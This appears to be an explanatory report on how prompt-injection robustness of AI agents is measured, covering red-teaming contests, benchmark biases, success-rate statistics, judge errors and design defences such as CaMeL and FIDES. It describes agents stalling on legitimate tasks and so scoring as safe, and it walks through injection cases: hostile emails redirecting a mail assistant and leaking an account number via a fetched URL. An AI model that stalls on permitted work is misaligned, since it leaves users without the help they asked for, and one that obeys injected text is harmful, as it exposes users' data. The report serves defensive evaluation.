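Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people were competing with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program, so a typical individual may not have been stronger than the program.

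A success rate averaged over a crowd's attempts can mislead. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, contestants succeeded in 9.3% of submissions with no defence and 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because contestants reused on one what they had learned on the other. The filter is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to attack.

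Gray Swan's competition ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant so that nobody could single out a particular company.

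Some rules made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that ran by default. Other rules made attacks harder. Each attack had to work within a single turn, and in most scenarios it counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

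Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since the average includes novices and a more skilled group would have succeeded more often. Several models would also have looked safer without one participant, who wrote a family of 63 closely related attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

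Competitions are still the best available source of attacks that a vendor's own staff would not think of. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them particularly for models that already resist the known static attacks. Few vendors can hold one for every release, so most will need an automated attacker for routine tests and human attackers for occasional ones.

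### Rankings that change with the test

Even a reasonable test can report rates that are too high or too low, and it often fails to rank the safer product first.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same hostile text in two places. One was a tool's output, such as a retrieved message. The other was the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. The tasks and scoring stayed the same. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two tests. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank in one test gave little indication of its rank in the other. The table shows three of the most extreme cases.

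| Model | Success through tool output | Success through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

For most models, testing only the tool's output missed little risk. The higher of the two rates exceeded the tool-output rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, mainly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The study used one main family of attack texts and did not adapt them, so other attacks might produce different reversals.

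Which column matters depends on the product. A stranger who emails the assistant controls the content of a message but not the description of the mail tool. If the assistant uses only tools its vendor wrote, Gemini 3 Flash looks like a much better choice than GPT-4.1. If customers can add tools from outside companies, the second column also matters, and the choice is no longer obvious.

A defence can also work against attacks in tool output but fail against attacks in tool descriptions. On three models in the banking tasks, repeating the user's request after the outside text lowered the success rate of attacks in tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%. For attacks in tool descriptions, the rate was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withholds tools stopped every attack of both kinds, but it also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

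Results also depend on what the attacker is trying to achieve. Most benchmarks use fixed targets unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password while the user is trying to set up a payment. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead built NTBench around near targets, which closely resemble what the user wanted, such as setting up the requested payment for the wrong amount. One set of near targets makes the result incorrect, and the other makes it harmful. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one of three attacks succeeded, for ten collections of document tasks and for AgentDojo.

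| Model | Documents: fixed | Documents: incorrect | Documents: harmful | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
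| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

Attacks with near targets succeeded more often against every model, although nobody had adapted the attacks to any particular model. In the document tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looks safer than Claude Opus 5 on fixed targets (0.4% against 2.4%) but much less safe on incorrect ones (33.0% against 19.2%). Reasoning was off for Sol and set to low for Opus 5, which may explain some of the difference.

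The higher rates partly reflect smaller harms. One of the banking targets raises a payment from 50 to 51, which most people would mind less than losing control of their account. The AgentDojo columns also use different checks. A near-target attack succeeds if the agent makes the specified tool call, while a fixed-target attack has to pass the benchmark's own test. But experts who reviewed a sample of the near targets for Gong and colleagues judged 87% to 98% of them, depending on the group, to be real errors or harms. For an assistant that summarises invoices, a changed account number could do as much harm as a stolen file, and a test with only fixed targets would miss it.

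Attack success also depends on the user's tasks. In the banking part of AgentDojo, *AutoDojo* attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence running. The attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do and 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the agent. A vendor can therefore pass more easily on tasks like "Summarise my mail" than on tasks like "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

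### Saturation, training and the models that supplied the attacks

A nearly saturated test can hide large differences between models. On NTBench's document tasks, six of the seven models had rates of 3.2% or less on fixed targets, but the same six ranged from 9.6% to 36.7% on incorrect targets. A vendor's lead on such a test may be no more than chance.

A score of zero can also come from an agent that does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. They then changed the prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act. Vendors should report how many of the users' tasks the agent completed in the same test, so that buyers can tell whether it resisted the attacks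 or simply failed to act.

Training can lower a score without making the product much safer. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it against injection attacks built from templates and reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96% by searching for attacks. Gong and colleagues found the same weakness with near targets, so the model had apparently learned to reject a particular style of attack.

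A vendor can train on the attacks in a benchmark without cheating. Gray Swan gives each partner laboratory all the competition attacks on that laboratory's models and on open models, so that the laboratory can make its models more robust. The benchmark is a sample from the same pool of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues do not report that any laboratory trained on attacks it later faced in the test, but a buyer cannot rule this out unless the vendor says it did not.

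Anthropic stopped reporting results for recent contest targets because of a bias in the opposite direction, which makes those models look worse. For each model and scenario, the original benchmark includes up to nine attacks that had succeeded, 2,679 in all.

About 2.5% of the benchmark's attacks, or 67, succeeded against Opus 4.5. These included at least 22 of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten that model. By a rough calculation, the rate without those 44 attacks would have been at most about 1.7%, so an equally robust model that had not been in the competition could have appeared a third safer. The same effect may explain part of the drop from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the competition, to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not.

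Both biases favour a vendor's newest model. The attacks were not collected against that model, and its developer may have trained it on attacks that succeeded against its predecessor. Leaving out recent targets removes the bias from collection but not the bias from training.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can repeat a public test, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Outsiders can also repair and extend a public test. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, added tasks such as running a malicious program on the user's computer, and published the revised version for others to use. If a test is private, buyers have to trust that its scenarios are sensible and that every vendor faced the same ones.

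A public set of attacks becomes less useful if developers train on it, whether deliberately or by collecting it with the rest of their training data. Publishing attacks that still work also makes them available to criminals. A private set stays useful for longer if its owner keeps it from the companies whose products it tests.

The better arrangement is to publish the scenarios and the scoring and keep most of the attacks private. Gray Swan largely does this. Its public kit contains everything except the attacks, and the company has released 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but not against any of the closed models. It runs the full benchmark for others on request and plans to renew it every quarter. Researchers can also run their own attacks in the public scenarios, as *AutoPI* did.

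The weak point is the data that Gray Swan shares with the laboratories. Developers have a good reason to want it, because learning from the attacks helps them make their products safer. The organisers could set aside some of the attacks for testing and give them to developers only after publishing the results. That would delay some improvements by a few months, but a score that buyers can believe seems worth the delay.

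### What to disclose about the attacks

A vendor does not need to publish its attacks to describe them. The examples here are for version 3.2 of the imaginary email assistant.

| Disclosure | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Who wrote the attacks, when, and against which model or product | 1,200 attacks from a public contest in March 2026, developed on other companies' models; 40 that an outside firm wrote for version 3.2 in October |
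| Adaptivity | Whether the attacker could revise attacks after seeing this product's responses, and what it saw | The contest attacks were fixed. The firm saw the assistant's replies but not the classifier's scores |
| Budget | Attempts, time, people and money; for an automated attacker, the model that wrote the attacks and how often it refused | Up to 100 tries per scenario by two testers over ten working days; no automated attacker |
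| Overlap with training | Which of these attacks, or attacks from the same source, the developers used to train the model or its safeguards | We trained the classifier on earlier contests from the same organiser. The model's developer has not told us what it used |
| Left untested | Surfaces, entry points, attacker's goals and kinds of user task | Calendar invitations, attachments, descriptions of outside tools, altered summaries, and open-ended requests |

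The entry on training will often be incomplete, because a vendor that builds on someone else's model may not know what it was trained on. The vendor should say so, as in the example. If a vendor leaves the entry out, buyers should assume some overlap, since they can't check for themselves.

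## Defining success and calculating the rate

After choosing the attacks, a tester has to decide what counts as a success and how to combine thousands of results into one figure. Either decision can change the figure more than switching products would. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. A program that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that checked whether the replies were specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7%. Many of the replies neither refused nor helped. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

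### What a rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors count survivors among the trial's patients to estimate survival among everyone with the disease. Testers likewise count successes on their own scenarios to estimate how often attacks of that kind would succeed. Four choices determine which quantity the testers are estimating.

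| Choice | What it settles | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Which harms the attackers pursue, and in what mix | Getting private mail forwarded to an outsider, in all 100 scenarios |
| Conditions | The attacker's access and resources, and the product's settings | Ten attempts, no view of the system prompt, default safeguards on |
| Success criterion | Which behaviour counts as a success | Private text reaches an outside address |
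| Aggregation | How single results become one rate | The share of scenarios with at least one success |

Two rates can be compared only if these choices match and each test validly measures what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues found mismatched comparisons in well-known jailbreaking papers, similar to ranking two drugs by comparing one's two-year survival rate with the other's three-year rate.

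In a 2023 paper, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their method with GCG, an attack that alters individual tokens. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method collected eight responses to each harmful request under each of 49 text-generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of these 392 responses for the judge. GCG took 500 steps to refine the text it added to a request, but then got only one response.

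If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. The 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses complied, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single response did. GCG may still be the weaker attack, but we can't tell from these two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have sampled one response to each of 392 texts that GCG produced along the way.

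To test how much repetition alone can achieve, they also sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge. Agent testers could run a similar baseline by repeating one crude injection as many times as the skilled attacker is allowed to try. This would show how much of the attacker's success came from persistence.

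Matching choices are not enough if the test is poor. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which breaks no reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's rules. A test of agents would have the same defect if its "harmful action" were something the user might have wanted.

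### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Suppose a tester attacks one scenario ten times and succeeds five times, then attacks a second scenario 90 times without success. Pooling the attempts gives a rate of 5%, but averaging the two scenarios' rates gives 25%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines the two rates separately for this reason. The two rates are equal if every scenario gets the same number of attempts, so testers should attack each scenario equally often where they can.

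The gap can be much larger when testers count a scenario as a success if any attempt succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without disguising them. Their language-model judge found no successes with one response to each request, but with 100 responses to each, it found at least one success for half of the requests.

*The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on how unreliable jailbreaks are, counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding, the rate is 97% under the usual rule and 3% under the paper's. A tester could label either figure "ASR at 5", so the label needs a definition beside it.

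If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, the formula gives about 60% after 90 attempts. It overestimates when some scenarios are easier to attack than others, which is probably why its figure was too high for GPT-5.6 Sol on the IPI benchmark. For example, if an attack always works in one of ten scenarios and never works in the other nine, the rate per attempt is 10%. The formula then predicts that 15 attempts would break 79% of the scenarios, but the true share stays at 10% however long the attacker keeps trying.

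Anthropic's July results for Claude Opus 5 show the same effect. In both tests below, extended reasoning was on, the safeguards were off, and the attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario.

| | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Scenarios broken, predicted by the formula | 67% | 66% |
| Scenarios broken, observed | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

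In coding, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, across 13 scenarios. In computer use, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. (Anthropic later lowered the computer-use rate.) A buyer who saw only the rates per attempt would think the model was equally robust in both settings.

Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. The rate per attempt roughly predicts how often someone will succeed by sending one hostile email to each of a million users. It understates the chance of success for someone who keeps writing to one company's lawyer, so the share of scenarios broken is a better guide to that attack. That share also matters to the vendor, which may be able to repair one weak scenario more easily than 13.

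Hofer and colleagues found a similar contrast between two kinds of attack on GPT-5. Attacks tailored to a single task succeeded 4.5% of the time, and attacks meant for many tasks succeeded 4.7%. But with four tries at producing an attack, tailored attacks succeeded on about 14% of the task pairs and general attacks on 30%.

A tester who has recorded 200 attempts per scenario can calculate the ASR at 15 attempts without running more. For each scenario, the tester calculates the chance that 15 attempts drawn at random from the 200 include at least one success, then averages over the scenarios. If three of the 200 attempts succeeded, the chance for that scenario is 21%. *Cortex* uses this method but counts an adaptive attack with several passes as a single attempt, because the later passes build on the earlier ones.

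Predicting the success rate for more attempts than the tester made requires a model of how much the chance of success varies between scenarios. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It follows that, for large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests are almost unbreakable. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

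Fitting their curve to the two coding figures for Opus 5 suggests that 2,000 attempts per scenario would break a little under 60% of the scenarios, while the simple formula predicts practically all of them. The 60% is a rough guess, because two numbers cannot show whether the curve fits and the attempts by Anthropic's attacker may not be independent. Feng and colleagues also found that one jailbreak had a lower success rate than another with one attempt but a higher rate with 15. If products behave the same way, a vendor that publishes only the ASR at 1 could appear more secure than a rival that does better against persistent attackers.

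### How much 13 of 40 can show

Forty scenarios are a small sample, so the 32.5% for coding is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One such method, the Wilson interval, works well for small tests. For an observed share p of n scenarios, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

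The interval is about 20% to 48% for 13 of 40, and about 1% to 31% for the one scenario broken out of 14 in computer use.

Many evaluators instead use the textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). If attacks succeed in one scenario of 14, this gives −6% to 21%, but a rate can't be negative. If no attacks succeed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that none ever will. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for small evaluations and also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results.

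A vendor that reports no successful attacks should also report an upper bound on the attack success rate. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If attackers could break a fraction p of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 would be (1 − p)¹²⁹. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2.3%, so 2.3% is the upper 95% bound. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives approximately the same bound, so a vendor that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 scenarios without a failure. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 2.9% because it is two-sided, so the vendor should name the method it used.

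The browser test included ten attempts on each scenario, 1,290 in all. Attempts on the same scenario are not independent, because they share a website, a user task and often the same weakness. If the agent ignores a fake invoice nine times, it will probably ignore it a tenth time, and the tenth result adds little information about how the agent would treat a forged calendar invitation. It is therefore not valid to divide three by 1,290, which would lower the bound to 0.23%.

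Treating related trials as independent can make intervals far too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, calculates intervals both with and without that assumption. Allowing for trials that share a prompt and a game widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1. The usual way to allow for such groups is to draw whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculate the rate and repeat this a few thousand times. For agents, each group would be a scenario with all its attempts. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that this resampling also produced intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, so it does not solve the problem of a very small test.

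Chance can also make a safeguard look harmful. In Anthropic's coding test, turning on the injection probes for Claude Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The probes probably didn't cause that increase, because with so few successes, a few lucky attempts in different scenarios could produce it.

When two products face the same scenarios, the results for each scenario can show whether a difference between them is likely to be chance, even when the totals can't. Attackers broke Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 in seven, but the published totals don't show how many of those scenarios overlap. If all seven are among the 13, the models differ on six scenarios, always in Sonnet 5's favour. Equally robust models would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. If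 attackers never broke both models in the same scenario, the models differ on 20, split 13 to 7, and equally robust models would produce a gap at least that large about 26% of the time.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or report one that never happened. Let a be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected attack success rate is:

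> E(ASR) = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, with half of all attacks succeeding against each. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected measured attack success rates are 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. A buyer would prefer the first system, even though the difference comes only from the judge's errors.

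Real judges make different mistakes on different products. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Testers should therefore report a judge's false positive and false negative rates for each product, since an overall accuracy figure can hide these differences.

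False positives matter most at the low rates vendors now publish. If 0.5% of attacks succeed and the judge catches them all but also flags 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. The problem grows when a single success counts a scenario as broken. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would report a success on 39.5% of goals after 50 tries each, and on 87% after 200, even if every attack had failed.

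A model that judges whether attacks succeeded can have high accuracy even when most of the successes it reports are false. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge to guide their search for attacks on GPT-5. It identified every real success, but only 29.4% of the successes it reported were real. Its accuracy was still 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it usually classified the failures correctly. Using it for the final count would have more than tripled the reported success rate. For that count, Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo's checks, which inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account after the agent has finished.

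A program that inspects the result can also miss successful attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents working in a computer terminal, with 40 tasks and 56 attacks. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run, and a rule-based program looked for traces such as changed credentials or stolen files. The average attack success rate across the models was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program.

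The judge and the program disagreed on about one run in ten. In roughly three quarters of those runs, the judge counted a success and the program did not, usually because the agent had started the attacker's task without finishing it. In the rest, the program often wrongly counted an ordinary action, such as writing a file, as part of the attack. The choice between them could reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 looked safer than Qwen2.5-14B according to the judge (12.6% against 20.9%) but less safe according to the program (19.6% against 14.6%).

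Three people then labelled a sample of the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini had missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied with the attack, and had wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151. Its total of 49 successes was still fairly close to their 60, because the wrong flags offset many of the misses. A majority vote of three judges from different companies did much better, catching 95% of the successes. The sample deliberately included many runs on which those judges had disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini's error rates on the whole benchmark are probably lower.

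For agents, a program that checks the final state is the better main judge where the harm leaves a clear trace, such as a message in an outsider's inbox. People should also read a sample of runs from each product, including some that the program counted as failures. If the sample is large enough to estimate the judge's error rates, the tester can rearrange the formula to correct the published figure:

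> a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example of the two equally safe systems, this returns 0.5 for both.

### What the agent still gets done

An agent that does very little can have an attack success rate of zero, so testers should also report the share of users' tasks it completes, both with and without attacks. The share completed under attack also reflects harm from injections that fail to steer the agent but still stop it from finishing its work, which the attack success rate doesn't count.

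In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, 3.2% according to the model judge. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the test's spending limit had cut many runs short, and an agent that stops early has less time to meet an injection or carry one out. A reader could have seen that something was wrong from the model's task completion rate under attack, which was only 42.5%.

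The trade-off can change how two products compare. These are the judge's figures for two of the other models:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 26.3% | 8.4% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 94.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-5 often did what the user asked and what the attacker asked in the same run, so its high completion rate under attack doesn't mean that those runs went well. The share of runs in which the agent both completed the task and resisted the attack would be more informative. The table shows only that this share is between 68.0% and 73.7% for GPT-5 and between 44.2% and 52.6% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 did better on this measure even though attackers succeeded against it about three times as often. A firm that handles confidential mail might still prefer Haiku 4.5, because one leaked file can do more harm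 than many unfinished tasks.

Vendors' claims about safeguards should also report both the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed, so that buyers can see how a safeguard affects the agent's work. On a set of INFUSE's most successful attacks, adding explicit warnings about injections to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% across five models. The share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

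### Keeping severity separate

A success rate gives every success the same weight. In INFUSE, one attack tries to add file names to the list of files that the version-control system ignores, and another tries to install a key that lets the attacker log in later. Each counts as one success if it works. An email assistant that wrongly marks messages as read in four scenarios would look twice as bad as one that forwards the merger file in two.

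Multiplying each success by a severity score and adding up the results would produce a single number, but the reader could no longer tell whether a product fails often in small ways or rarely in disastrous ones. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues advise against folding severity, cost and compliance into one indicator for this reason. A separate column that counts broken scenarios by type of harm is easier to read and to check. (Outside testers also score the severity of single findings, which serves a different purpose.)

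Dividing the scenarios this way leaves few in each group, so the bounds become much wider. If ten scenarios attempt data theft and the agent resists them all, the upper 95% bound on the success rate of those attacks is 26%. A vendor that wants to advertise "no data theft in testing" should print that bound beside the claim or test more scenarios of that type.

### The numbers to publish

The table gives a minimum set of numbers, with invented results for version 3.2 of the email assistant.

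| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Private text reaches an outside address |
| Size of the test | 100 scenarios, ten attempts on each |
| Successful attempts | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 2 of 100 (2%); 95% Wilson interval 0.6% to 7.0% |
| ASR at k | 0.5% at 1, 1.5% at 5, 2% at 10 |
| Incomplete runs | 12 runs crashed, and the testers repeated them |
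| Judge and its errors | A program checked outgoing mail. Two people read all 5 reported successes and 200 of the reported failures and agreed with every verdict |
| Usefulness | The assistant completed 93% of tasks without attacks and 90% under attack. In 89.7% of attacked runs it completed the task and resisted the attack |
| Severity | One scenario leaked a merger document and the other a lunch invitation |

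The entry for the judge is the weakest in the table. Finding no errors in 200 reported failures leaves an upper bound of about 1.5% on the error rate. At that rate, the judge could have missed about 15 successes among all 995 reported failures, three times as many as the program found. To rule this out, the vendor would have to check several hundred more runs, or choose them from the scenarios where a miss seems most likely.

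The vendor should also publish a file with the number of attempts and successes for each scenario. Readers could then calculate the ASR at any k up to ten, resample whole scenarios to get their own intervals, and compare the assistant with a rival on each scenario used to test both.

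## Claims that rest on design instead of test results

Instead of a measured rate, a seller can offer a guarantee based on the system's design. For the email assistant, the guarantee might be that text in an incoming message can never make the assistant send mail to an address the user hasn't approved. Software around the model blocks the action, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile email

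The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, introduced in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It extends an earlier proposal by the software developer Simon Willison, who explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). The design divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but never the mail, and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads the mail and answers questions about it, but has no tools.

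If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the planner writes a program that fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the summary. The hidden instruction to forward the merger correspondence reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The program has no step that sends mail, and nothing in the mail can add one.

Now suppose the user writes, "Send the merger agreement to our lawyer. Her address is in this morning's mail." The planner might write this program:

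```
mail = get_mail(since="today")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find our lawyer's address", mail)
file = find_file("merger agreement")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

This program sends mail, so an attacker can try to change where the mail goes. A stranger writes that the lawyer has a new address, and the quarantined model returns that address. Under Willison's original proposal, the attacker would receive the file. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. The label on `address` shows that it came from the mail, which strangers can write. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to recipients from a trusted source". The address fails the check, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

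*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. Hostile text may affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The second is that every tool call obeys the stated policy. The lawyer example needs the second part because the attacker changed the data without changing the plan.

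### What the guarantee costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, includes a rerun of CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing design completed 59. A competitor's rerun may not show CaMeL at its best. For example, CaMeL's planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to AgentDojo's tool descriptions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss of completed tasks from such designs at up to 30% on the same benchmark.

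The policy checks account for part of the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks on as with them off. A vendor that quotes CaMeL's security with the checks on and its usefulness with them off is describing two different configurations.

CaMeL lowers the success rate less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran teams of CaMeL agents on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs had no data policies, so a customer who adds them should expect a larger drop. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. When a CaMeL agent finds something unexpected, it can follow only the branches its planner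 foresaw, whereas an ordinary agent can call another tool.

Operating a computer through its screen is harder, because the planner has to foresee every pop-up and failed click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote much longer programs, averaging about 41 tool calls compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that didn't use the design. That is a large loss, but it was previously unclear whether the design could operate a computer at all.

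### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data and checks each tool call, but its planner works one step at a time and may choose to read untrusted text. Doing so marks the planner's whole context as untrusted, and the policy then blocks sensitive tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. One lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data led to it, and the other lets the agent send information only to people who are already allowed to read it.

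The second policy can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his mail. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written to him. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

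On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without policy checks, and none on FIDES with policy checks. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
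| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks reduce the number of tasks an ordinary agent completes, except in travel, and FIDES recovers much of that loss. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the banking losses are deliberate, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

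### Taking permissions away

The simplest design claim is that the agent lacks the tool an attacker would need. An assistant that can read mail but not send it cannot forward a confidential merger file by email, but it might leak the file another way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up a private account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. It cannot send mail, but it can fetch web pages. An attacker sends an email instructing it to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. When the assistant requests the page, the attacker receives the number.

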